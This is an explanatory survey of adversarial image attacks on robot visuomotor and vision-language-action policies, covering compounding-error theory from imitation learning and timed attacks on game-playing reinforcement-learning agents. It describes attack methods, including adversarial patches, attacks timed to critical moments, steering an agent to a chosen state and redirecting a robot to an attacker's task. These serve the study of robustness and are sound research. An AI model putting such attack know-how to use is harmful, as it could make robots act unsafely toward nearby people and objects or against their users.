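# How adversarial camera inputs compound over time in closed-loop robot control

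## What changes when the attacked model drives a robot

A visuomotor policy is a trained model that maps a robot's camera images directly to actions. Many of these policies learned by imitation, copying recorded human demonstrations. Like image classifiers, they can be attacked with image changes that would not mislead a person but greatly change the model's output. An attacked classifier gives a wrong label, whereas an attacked policy makes a wrong movement, which changes what the camera sees next. Control in which actions affect later observations this way is called closed-loop control. Early errors can then cause later ones, which is known as compounding error, and some of the damage can outlast the altered image.

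### One image, one prediction

The standard way of testing an attack comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced neural networks' vulnerability to the near-linear way they add up their inputs. Tiny changes to each pixel sum to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. They altered images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits legible, and a type of network that misread fewer than 1% of clean digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead optimized a small, conspicuous image region, an adversarial patch, to mislead a classifier in any scene. A network that recognised a photographed banana with 97% confidence reported a toaster with 99% confidence when the printed patch was on the same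 table.

Both teams scored their attacks in the same way. They took a set of images x_i with correct labels y_i, applied a perturbation δ_i to each, and ran the classifier C once per image. They then counted how often C(x_i ⊕ δ_i), where ⊕ means applying the perturbation, differed from y_i or, for the toaster, matched the attacker's chosen label. Brown and colleagues did this on 400 randomly chosen images for each patch size.

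This test is convenient because the images are independent of one another. The dataset is fixed in advance, so the label the classifier gives image 16 has no effect on image 17. A researcher can shuffle the images, or spread them over a hundred machines, and get the same result.

### The loop

Consider instead an arm that has to pick up a mug and place it in a basket. Let s_t stand for the physical state at control step t: the arm's joints, the gripper, the mug, the basket. The camera turns the state into an image o_t, the policy π turns the image into an action a_t, and physics, written f, turns the state and the action into the next state:

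o_t = R(s_t),  a_t = π(o_t),  s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, a study of attacks that make a robot dangerous to the people and objects around it, write the loop in essentially this form, with a written instruction as a further input to the policy. The attacked version needs one extra symbol. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, write R(s) ⊕ δ for the image that the policy receives when a patch δ covers part of the view. With a tilde on everything that happens under attack, the loop becomes

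õ_t = R(s̃_t) ⊕ δ,  ã_t = π(õ_t),  s̃_{t+1} = f(s̃_t, ã_t)

The attacker changes only the first equation, not the policy's weights, the instruction or the physics. But the action ã_t depends on δ, so the next state s̃_{t+1} and the camera's image of it do too. After one step, the perturbation affects the policy's input both directly, through the patch, and indirectly, through the scene that the patch helped to create.

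Suppose the patch makes the arm reach two centimetres to the left of the mug. The next image accurately shows the gripper there. If the patch now vanishes, õ_t = R(s̃_t), and the policy receives a clean image of a situation that perhaps no demonstrator ever got into.

A robot policy may well correct a mistake caused by an attack, because it gets feedback from new camera images as it acts. A classifier gets no such feedback because it judges each image only once. An attack can therefore do more or less damage in closed-loop control than a single-image test would suggest, depending on whether the policy corrects deviations faster than they grow. Theorists of imitation learning have studied this question since 2010.

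Most of the recent attacks target vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are visuomotor policies built on a vision-language model. They take a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the basket", along with the images. Each call to the policy, or query, often returns a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, instead of a single action. OpenVLA-OFT, the VLA model that Wu and colleagues attacked, returns eight actions per query and runs at 20 actions a second, so each query sets the arm's actions for 0.4 seconds. If a policy reads only the current image, an altered frame has an effect only when it coincides with a query, but it can then spoil eight actions.

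An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success or the step limit. Much of the experimental work uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks grouped into suites such as Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In *BadWAM*, for example, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) ran 40 LIBERO tasks 20 times each for every main result, a total of 800 episodes, and reported the share in which the robot completed the task. Each episode contains many queries.

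### How an error outlasts its frame

An error can still do harm after the images are clean again if it has changed the physical state or the policy's internal memory, or has used up steps that the robot needed.

The physical state is the obvious one. Li and colleagues describe an attacked episode in which the arm starts sensibly, drifts, knocks over nearby objects and then cannot get hold of the second object it needs. No clean picture will set those objects upright. (Their attack ran at every query, so this episode cannot show how much of the failure would have remained had it stopped.)

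The robot's own body is also part of the state that an attack can alter. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated policies on noisy readings of an object's position, a simpler input than a camera image. Because demonstrators steer toward the object, the arm's position helps indicate where the object is, and the policies learned to rely on it and discount the noisy reading. On recorded states, this made them look robust. Diffusion policies on a can-moving task were about a quarter as sensitive to the reading as a policy trained without noise. Malili then ran the policies in closed loop with a constant error in the reading. The arm's position now resulted from the policy's own earlier moves, which the false reading had already skewed, so the arm's position and the reading were wrong in the same direction. All 15 policies that passed the pre-registered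 checks were more sensitive in closed loop than on recorded states, and 8 of them followed the false reading all the way.

A policy with a longer memory m_t computes a_t = π(o_t, m_t) and then stores something from o_t for later, so a corrupted image can affect later decisions without changing anything in the physical world. Zhang and An (2026) note in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* that most VLA models act on the current image or a short window of recent ones, so this effect barely exists for them.

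Zhang and An show that memory alone can make a robot fail, even without an attacker. Their robot has to pick up a cube and put it down a set number of times, then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames, spread evenly over the episode so far. When they made the robot stand still twice, for five seconds each time, nothing relevant to the task changed, but successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50. Nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early, as if the robot had counted the pauses as progress on the task. When they repeated the pauses but kept those frames out of the memory, successes returned to within three of the original 47. An attacker who planted misleading frames in the memory could probably cause similar failures, though the experiment did not test this.

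In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) also isolated the effect of past inputs on a policy's actions. They built 64 pairs of histories that end in the same camera image, arm pose and instruction, and differ only in which tray a block originally came from. The policy has to return the block to that tray. It produced different actions within every pair, and the difference could not have been predicted from the current image alone. However, it chose the correct tray for both histories on every random seed in only 20 pairs.

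The last route is the step budget, the number of control steps an episode may still use before it counts as failed. Suppose an attack makes the arm hover over the wrong bowl for 40 steps, which is two seconds at OpenVLA-OFT's speed, and the arm then returns to exactly where it was. The state is the same, and a policy without memory retains nothing from the detour, but it has 40 fewer steps in which to finish. This matters because these episodes tend to end by running out of steps. Wu and colleagues removed the patch partway through and let the robot continue. Every failure they observed came from exhausting the budget, and no object left the workspace.

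A benchmark designer chooses the step budget, however, so running out of steps does not depend on the robot alone. A more generous limit might turn some failures into slow successes. Wu and colleagues gave every condition the same number of remaining steps when they measured recovery, so that the limit would not skew their comparisons.

### Action deviation and episode success

Researchers measure attacks on policies in two main ways. The per-frame measure is action deviation, the difference between the action predicted from the attacked image and the action predicted from the clean image of the same state. Wu and colleagues compute it as

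d_t = (1/D) · ‖π(R(s_t) ⊕ δ) − π(R(s_t))‖₁

where D is the number of components in the action (the norm just adds up the absolute differences). The per-episode measure is whether the robot completed the task.

Action deviation compares two predictions for the same state s_t, so it leaves out whatever the attack did to bring the robot into s_t. Once the patch is removed, d_t is zero from that frame on by definition, even if the mug is lying on its side. Action deviation measures how strongly an image misleads the policy at one moment, but it doesn't measure the harm the attack has already done.

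The clearest evidence that a policy can have low per-frame error and still fail at its task comes from policies that were not under attack. In this evidence, per-frame error is the distance from a demonstrator's action, not from the policy's own clean prediction. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared these errors with the results of 930 trials on a real low-cost arm. The policy with the smallest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In most of its failures, the arm never left its resting position, which a test on demonstrations cannot detect because the demonstrator always moved. The comparison between policies is partly unfair because Cowling scored them over different numbers of future steps. But two policies scored over the same number of steps had nearly identical errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials.

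A perturbation that works better on recorded images can work worse when the robot is moving. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied perturbations meant to make a robot carry out a different task from the one its user asked for. In one scene, three perturbations matched the attacker's intended actions more closely on recorded images than a fourth did. In execution, those three strayed further from the intended path and failed, while the fourth succeeded. This is a single example, but it shows the mechanism. Once the robot moved differently, the recorded images no longer matched what it would see.

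Per-frame measures still have some use. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that across 50 trained policies, those with lower action error generally had higher success rates, although the error could not reliably rank policies of similar quality. Li and colleagues found that failed episodes had accumulated much larger action shifts than successful ones. The size of the shift is therefore informative, but its direction and timing also matter. In an extreme case, Zhang, Xiang and Chen found that at one decision in a block-swapping task, changing the memory changed every action but never changed which tray the robot went for.

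In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) blurred the stored images of navigation policies and measured how far the predicted movements shifted. This is a fair measure of how much the policies use their memory. But because they ran each policy along the correct route, the experiment doesn't show whether a robot steering itself with blurred images would have reached its destination.

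Episode success also misses some effects of an attack. A policy that makes a wrong move, corrects it and finishes gets the same score as one that makes no mistakes. A policy can also complete the task unsafely, so Huang and colleagues count safety violations separately from task failures. If an arm swings the knife through the space reserved for a person and then slices the apple, both the task and the attack have succeeded.

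### Why 90% is not 90%

An attack that fools a classifier on 90% of images is barely comparable to one that makes a robot fail in 90% of its episodes, even though the two sound equally strong.

Attack success is measured per image for a standalone model but per episode for a robot. An episode of 200 steps at eight actions per query contains 25 queries. If a single bad chunk always ruined the task, an attack that produced one at 9% of queries, independently each time, would ruin 1 − 0.91^25 of episodes, or about 90%. An attack that moved the arm by a few millimetres at 90% of queries, in directions that mostly cancel, might ruin none. Real attacks fall between these extremes, and their queries are not independent because they share one physical state. Converting a per-image rate into a per-episode rate therefore requires a description of how the robot and its surroundings respond.

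Huang and colleagues point out that a single frame of a robot's task also has no explicit correct output. Every photograph in a classification test has a correct label, whereas a robot arm can approach a mug from many angles. Researchers judge an attack at the end of the episode, and the result depends on what they count as success. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. Ye and colleagues count it only if the robot completes the attacker's task, which is much harder to achieve.

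Robot policies often fail even without an attack. By contrast, the classifiers in the early work were nearly perfect on clean digits, so the attack caused almost all of the 89.4% error rate. Wu and colleagues also tested the original OpenVLA model on LIBERO-Long, where it completed 54.2% of clean episodes, 24.2% with a patch of random pixels in view and 0.8% with the adversarial patch. The failure rate with the adversarial patch was about 99%, but the model already failed 46% of clean episodes. Covering part of the view with noise added another 30 percentage points, which leaves about 23 for the adversarial content of the patch.

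To exclude failures that the attack did not cause, Li and colleagues, in one analysis, count only the episodes that the robot completes without an attack and measure the fraction of those that the attack turns into failures. This measure is still inexact, because repeating a closed-loop run does not always give the same result. Zhang and An ran one condition twice with the same starting scenes and random seeds, and the two runs differed by 8 episodes out of 50.

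## How small control errors grow: theory from 2010 to 2025

A policy trained on demonstrations will sometimes act differently from the demonstrator even when its camera image is clean. Ross and Bagnell (2010, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*) showed that these mistakes can hurt performance over a whole task far more than their frequency suggests. They studied behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded pairs of observations and expert actions and treats each pair as unrelated to the others.

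Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that a kart is off the track. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the policy's expected total cost would exceed the expert's by at most Tε. In closed loop, mistakes do affect later inputs, and the excess can be up to T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 300, which is 15 seconds at 20 actions a second, these limits are 0.3 and 90.

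### Where the square comes from

Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it is in the kind of state the expert visits, and ε correctly describes its error rate. After the mistake, it may be in a state the expert never visited. Because ε does not measure its error rate there, the proof assumes the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step. The policy has T opportunities to make its first mistake, each with an average probability of ε, and each mistake can affect up to T steps. Multiplying these gives T²ε.

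The average reaches 90 spoiled steps only if the mistakes come early. Because ε is an average over steps, a policy with ε = 0.001 could have a 30% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. It would then spoil all 300 steps in 30% of episodes, an average of 90 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, about 74% of episodes contain no mistake and many of the others go wrong late, so the average is about 41 spoiled steps, which is still more than a hundred times 0.3.

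Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that nobody can improve the bound in general, because some problems reach it. They also cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous output as input. If the program errs once in a thousand predictions when the previous item is correct, then by Kääriäinen's formula it gets about 37 items wrong in a sequence of 300.

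*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same problem in a racing game, where a program learned to map screen images to steering angles. The kart fell off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra demonstration data fixed this. A linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out data was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting. Instead, a small steering error put the kart off-centre, the next image looked unlike most of the training images, and the policy steered worse still. The human driver had rarely been near the edge, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back.

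Bagnell adds that T is better thought of as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep having consequences, than as the literal number of decisions. A kart that drifts and returns to the centre within ten steps has an effective horizon of about ten, however long the race. For a robot arm, the horizon may be half a second if the arm is only slightly out of place, or the rest of the episode if it has knocked something over.

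### Collecting labels where the policy goes

When a policy meets states the expert never showed it, one remedy is to get the expert's advice in those states. An early version by Ross and Bagnell trained a separate policy for every time step. The learner fits a policy for step 1, runs it, and hands control to the expert, whose actions provide the training data for step 2, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will meet in use. This stops errors from compounding, but a 300-step task needs 300 policies.

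Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) needs only one policy at a time. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then controls the system, and the expert labels every state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The kart still runs wide at the corner because the policy is steering, but the dataset now includes the correct steering for that situation. The algorithm adds the labeled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats. In early rounds, when the policy is poor, the expert can take some of the actions so that the data does not fill up with hopeless situations.

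The benefit depends on how much a single wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues call the largest such increase u. They proved that the total cost of a policy with error rate ε *on the states it visits itself* is at most uTε higher than the expert's. To see why, imagine the expert taking over for the last step of the task, then for the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Moving the handover one step earlier changes the total cost by at most u times the chance that policy and expert disagree at that step. Adding up the T changes gives uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake with at most 10 extra steps, then u = 10, and with ε = 0.001 and T = 300 the policy loses at most 3 steps. If a mistake can be irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

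DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies it has trained will have an error rate on its own states close to that of the best single policy for all the data collected. That best policy's error rate may be worse than the original ε, since it now has to handle both the racing line and the verge. According to Bagnell, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve accurately, or some policy matches the teacher with roughly Tε error. The proof covers only certain kinds of learning algorithm, and he relies on experience, not theory, for the claim that DAgger works well with others.

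In Ross and colleagues' kart experiment, each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images with steering labels. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never included Mario standing against one. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get out because early policies got stuck there and the planner labelled those frames.

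### Errors in a continuous action

A Mario policy either presses a button or doesn't, so a sufficiently good learner can match the expert exactly on nearly every frame. A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as moving a few millimetres forward or rotating a fraction of a degree. A learner will practically never match them exactly, so ε, the probability of *any* difference, becomes useless.

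In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in which the expert's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n noise-free samples, the learner can learn the function to within an error of about 1/n, but its expected rate of inexact answers is still 1. With ε = 1 and T = 300, the T²ε bound is 90,000, although the task's total cost can't exceed 300.

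The natural fix is to measure how far the action is from the expert's. Small distances are achievable, so what matters is how the system responds to them. Simchowitz and colleagues deliberately assumed a system that responds well. Take two copies of it with states x and x′, and let them start in different places and receive different actions u and u′. The assumption is that

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k≤t} C·ρ^{t−k}·‖u_k − u′_k‖

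where C is a constant of at least 1 and ρ is less than 1. Control theorists call this exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It means that the effect of a different starting point, or of a wrong action, fades by a constant factor at each step. The authors required it of the physical system on its own and also of the system under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic, and both the expert and the system are smooth, with no sudden jumps.

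The learner gets n recorded episodes, doesn't know the system's dynamics, and can't try anything out. The main theorem covers learners that return a "simple policy", whose average action depends smoothly on the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some tasks that meet all these conditions, a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as it likes with enough data. But when any simple policy runs for T steps, its error is larger by a factor that grows at least like 1.05^T. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and over two million after 300, although the growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Without further contact with the system, the result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, even if it knows the true cost of every outcome.

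It seems odd that a stable system and a stable expert could lead to this. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the constants, and with states made up of two numbers x and y, they are:

- System A: x becomes 1.5x + 0.75y, and y becomes −0.75x
- System B: x becomes −0.875x + 0.75y, and y becomes 0

The policy's action is added to each. If the policy does nothing, both systems settle to zero. In system A, x would grow by 50% at every step if y did not counteract the growth.

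In the demonstrations that matter here, x is always zero, and the expert's action cancels the effect of y on x. A learner that copies this faithfully also removes what was holding x back in system A. From then on, x is multiplied at every step by 1.5 + a in system A or by −0.875 + a in system B, where a is the strength of the policy's own response to x. The recordings contain no information about a, because x never differed from zero in them. Keeping x under control requires a to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B. No value does both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies x by about 1.19 per step in size, whichever system it is. A 1 mm error would grow to about 17 cm in 30 steps. (In the full proof, an ordinary imitation error in another part of the task supplies the first small deviation in x.)

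Here, the feedback between an imperfect policy and its surroundings creates the instability. In a simulation of such a system, error on held-out demonstrations fell as training went on, but performance worsened when the policy controlled the system. Random actions did worse than the trained policies at first but better in the long run, because the system's own stability kept their errors from accumulating.

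Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable without a controller, errors can grow like 2^T for any method that learns only from the expert's trajectories, even if its policy has memory or behaves erratically. The minimum number of state dimensions the theorem requires grows with the logarithm of T.

### What prevents exponential growth

The most direct way to avoid this growth is to learn a policy that itself keeps the system stable. In that case Simchowitz and colleagues bound the policy's error in use by C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's states, where L limits how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30, regardless of the task's length. But a learner that does not know the dynamics can't check whether its policy has this property, and the two-system example relies on this.

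Policies that are not simple, as the theorem defines the term, can also avoid exponential error growth. A policy with memory could infer which of the two systems it is controlling from the result of its last action. Predicting several actions at once also breaks the theorem's conditions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long action chunks avoid exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, count reduced compounding error as one of several reasons chunking helps cloned policies.

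Stability without feedback can be a realistic condition for robot arms. Zhang and colleagues note that many policies only choose where the gripper should move next, while a fast low-level controller drives the motors to that position. This controller makes the arm's response to position commands stable, but it does not stabilize the objects on the table. A mug that has rolled away does not return to where it would have been, so a system that includes the mug may not meet the definition even when the arm does.

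Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the error of ordinary behaviour cloning in use grows only in proportion to T if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough around the usual path. Experts who do the task neatly don't produce such data, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the recordings show how the expert responds. Unlike DAgger, this does not require the expert to label the policy's mistakes afterwards. In a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as the more elaborate iterative methods. In a simulated humanoid task, DAgger could do worse than adding noise, partly because the early policies behaved so badly that the states they reached were not worth labelling.

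The exponential results are all worst-case results. They show that there are tasks where errors grow exponentially, but a given robot task may be nothing like them. Experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) suggest that the size of the problem depends a good deal on the amount of data. The experimenters tried several ways of reducing compounding error and expected that policies would then do better with more frequent feedback, but the best interval between queries changed only modestly. Compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations.

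### A worked example in centimetres

One equation is enough to show how the same error can fade, persist or grow. Let d_t be the distance in centimetres between the gripper and where it should be at step t, and let b_t be the push that a wrong action adds at that step:

d_{t+1} = λ·d_t + b_t

The number λ combines the effects of the physics and the policy's corrections. With λ = 0.9, the robot removes a tenth of the gap at every step. With λ = 1, it does not correct the gap, which stays the same size. With λ = 1.1, its reactions widen the gap, as in the two-system example. For λ below 1, this is the simplest form of the stability definition of Simchowitz and colleagues, with C = 1 and ρ = λ.

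Suppose the gripper starts in the right place, something pushes it 1 cm at each of 10 steps, and then the pushes stop for 20 steps.

| λ | Gap after 10 pushes | Gap after 20 more steps without pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 107 cm |

When the pushes end, the largest gap is about two and a half times the smallest. Twenty steps later, it is more than a hundred times as large. The last figure is unrealistic for an arm on a table, because something would get in the way first and a single constant λ can only describe small deviations. But the comparison shows why the robot's state when an error source disappears is a poor guide to how the episode will end.

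λ also determines which pushes matter most. A push made k steps ago now counts for λ^k times its original size. With λ = 0.9, a 1 cm push has shrunk to 0.35 cm after ten steps, so the most recent pushes dominate. With λ = 1.1, the same push has grown to 2.6 cm, and the oldest pushes do the most damage.

Spacing the pushes out keeps the gap smaller for a robot that corrects itself. With λ = 0.9, a push at every step drives the gap up to a steady 10 cm. With a push at every fourth step, the gap settles into a cycle that peaks at 2.9 cm, because the robot removes about a third of it between pushes. With λ = 1, the gap grows without limit, and pushing only every fourth step cuts its growth rate to a quarter.

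Suppose the gripper can pick up the mug only if it is within 2 cm of the right place when it closes. After the 10 pushes, the robot with λ = 0.9 is 6.5 cm off and would miss. After 12 clean steps it is back within 2 cm, and it succeeds if the gripper closes then. At λ = 1, it misses however long it waits. At λ = 1.1, even a single 1 cm push causes a miss if the gripper closes eight or more steps later, because the gap has grown past 2 cm by then.

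The tolerance also means that a small difference between disturbances can decide whether the gripper succeeds or fails. With λ = 0.9 again and a push at every fourth step, the gap falls from 2.9 cm to 2.1 cm before the next push arrives, so the gripper is never close enough. With a push at every fifth step, the gap cycles between 2.4 and 1.6 cm, and the gripper is close enough at three steps out of five. Under a constant push of 1.9 mm per step, the gap settles at 1.9 cm and the gripper never misses, while under a push of 2.1 mm it settles at 2.1 cm, which is too far. An experimenter who recorded only successes and failures would see a sharp threshold, even though the equation doesn't contain one.

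The same example illustrates u, the total harm from one mistake when a competent controller acts afterward. The errors left by a single 1 cm push, summed over all later steps, total 1/(1 − λ) cm, which is 10 cm when λ = 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Ross and colleagues mention a result of the same form for u in systems where the influence of past states fades exponentially.

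### When someone chooses the errors

In all of this theory, ε is the policy's error rate on ordinary inputs. An adversarial patch changes the inputs, so the policy's chance of a mistake at the first attacked frame is not ε, even though the robot is still where the expert would have been. One could put the policy's error rate on attacked images into the formula, but the resulting bound would usually be useless. With T = 300, T²ε exceeds 300, the maximum possible cost of the task, as soon as the policy errs on more than one frame in 300.

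An average also doesn't show when the errors happen. Three pushes of 1 cm in an episode of 300 steps average only 0.1 mm per step. With λ = 0.9, they leave the gripper 2.7 cm out of place if they come directly before it closes, and it misses the mug. If they come 15 steps earlier, the error shrinks to less than 6 mm by the time the gripper closes, and the grasp succeeds. An attacker can choose the worst moment, while ordinary errors fall there only by chance.

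The direction of the errors matters for the same reason. Ordinary mistakes often point in different directions and partly cancel. If each of the ten 1 cm pushes went left or right at random, the final gap with λ = 0.9 would typically be about 2.2 cm, compared with 6.5 cm if they all went the same way, even though the action error at each step is the same size. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that errors in some directions can be far more dangerous than in others, and that the demonstrations may contain no information about the dangerous directions, so an attacker who found one would need only a small push.

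The equation itself may understate the effect of an attack. It models the attack as a series of pushes and assumes that λ doesn't change, but a patch that stays in view also corrupts the images the policy uses to correct itself. A policy that removes a tenth of the gap at each step on clean images may remove none of it with the patch present, or may steer the wrong way. λ would then have one value during the attack and another once the patch is gone, and researchers would have to measure each separately.

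DAgger's guarantee covers only the states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes. An attack can take the robot to states that neither the expert nor the unattacked policy would ever reach, and the expert will have labelled none of them unless the attack was running during data collection.

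## Timed attacks on game-playing agents and cars, 2017 to 2025

Researchers first studied when to attack a policy, as well as how, in programs that play Atari video games. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward such as the game's score. Each move changes the next screen, as in robot control, and the final score reflects the attack's total damage.

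### Every frame, or only the frames that matter

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command with three learning algorithms. They then altered every frame slightly to push the agent away from the action it favoured. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered screen as a normal image would have erased the attack. Another version changed only a few pixels, but by large amounts. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one.

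This attack repeats the single-image test at every step and computes each perturbation independently of the others. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) asked whether the attack needed to perturb every frame. They attacked a Pong agent, also with a bound of 0.001, and compared several exposure patterns (choices of which frames to perturb).

Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the rest clean did little harm, probably in part because a paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame has nine clean frames in which to move back. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and keeping it in place until the next one worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, so the perturbation didn't need to match each frame exactly.

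The most interesting pattern used the agent's value function, its estimate of the reward still to come. In Pong, this estimate rises when the agent is close to scoring, and Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the estimate passed a threshold. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which altered 125. They plotted the rewards but did not tabulate them, so the size of the difference is approximate. Altering 125 frames at that rate implies an episode of about 1,250 frames, so the timed attack also altered roughly a tenth of the frames if its episodes were about as long.

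Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated the choice of when to attack as an optimization problem. In an episode of L steps, an attacker can attack or not attack at each step, which gives 2^L possible attack patterns. The ideal attacker picks the pattern that leaves the agent with the least reward while attacking no more than a fixed number of steps. An episode of 20 steps already has over a million patterns, and the steps can't be evaluated separately because each attack changes the screens that follow.

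They used a shortcut instead. At each step, they compared the probabilities the agent gave to its most likely and least likely actions. If the gap was large, they perturbed the input to try to make the agent take the least likely action. At step 84 of one Pong episode, the gap was large and the agent's most likely action was to move up. The perturbation made it move down, and it missed the ball. The same kind of perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score.

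Across five games and two learning algorithms, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. Agents trained with the stronger algorithm, A3C, withstood the attack better in every game except Pong.

The shortcut's weakness is that it measures how much the current choice matters to the agent, not how an error develops afterwards. If a small early deviation grows over time, as in the unstable examples of Simchowitz and colleagues, the most damaging moment may be one at which the agent has no strong preference. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack that looks ahead to choose its moment and needs only one or two attacked steps. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists one step for TORCS, a car-racing simulator,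 and two for Pong and Breakout. A second attack, which trained an adversary to decide when to attack, needed fewer than five steps in four simulated movement tasks. These counts are not directly comparable with the 25% of Lin and colleagues, who had to match the damage done over a whole game, whereas one mistake can end a race.

Critical moments are also rare in driving. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) gives the example of an intersection, where the best time to attack is often while the car is crossing. A strict limit on the number of attacks gives an adversary fewer chances to learn what works, so the paper's method first guides it with adversaries trained on other tasks. Later experiments attacked during only part of a run, both on robot-arm policies and, as in *ARB4WM* (2026), on agents that plan with a learned model of the world.

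### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also built an attack that tries to steer the agent to a chosen state. A model predicts future screens from a sequence of actions, and a planner searches for a sequence that ends near the target. The attack then perturbs the agent's input to make it take the first action in the plan. After the game moves on, the planner starts again from the new screen.

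The replanning puts the attacker in a closed loop too. If the agent doesn't take the intended action, the next plan starts from wherever the agent ended up. This helps avoid the failures that Ye and colleagues saw nine years later, when the robot strayed from the recorded path.

In three of the five games, the attack reached the target more than 70% of the time when the target was less than about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate. An attack succeeded if the final screen closely resembled the target screen. The researchers generated each target by playing random actions from a saved position, so the agent could always reach it. The experiment shows that an attacker can control where an agent goes over a few dozen steps, but not that they can cause any disaster they choose.

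### False observations, true states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward R for each move, and probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

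Their *state-adversarial* version adds an adversary that replaces the true state s in the agent's observation with a false one, ŝ, chosen from a set B(s) of states close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and s. For example, a car with a wrong position reading may plan a route that is sensible from the false position but hits a wall next to its true one.

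For a fixed policy π, the total discounted reward V(s) that it can still expect under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Only the policy uses the false state, while the physics and the reward depend on the true state. Because the adversary's objective includes future reward through the term γV(s′), the most harmful perturbation is not necessarily the one that changes the current action most.

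Zhang and colleagues found that an attack that changes an agent's actions as much as possible at every step does not always do much harm. In a simulated walking task, an ordinary agent scored 4,620 on average without an attack, 4,480 with random noise, and 4,469 under such an attack. An attack guided by an estimate of the long-term reward reduced the score to 914 with the same perturbation bound. On a simulated humanoid, though, the two attacks were almost equally harmful, reducing the score from 5,271 to 1,140 and 1,036. These agents read numbers describing their state, such as joint angles, instead of images.

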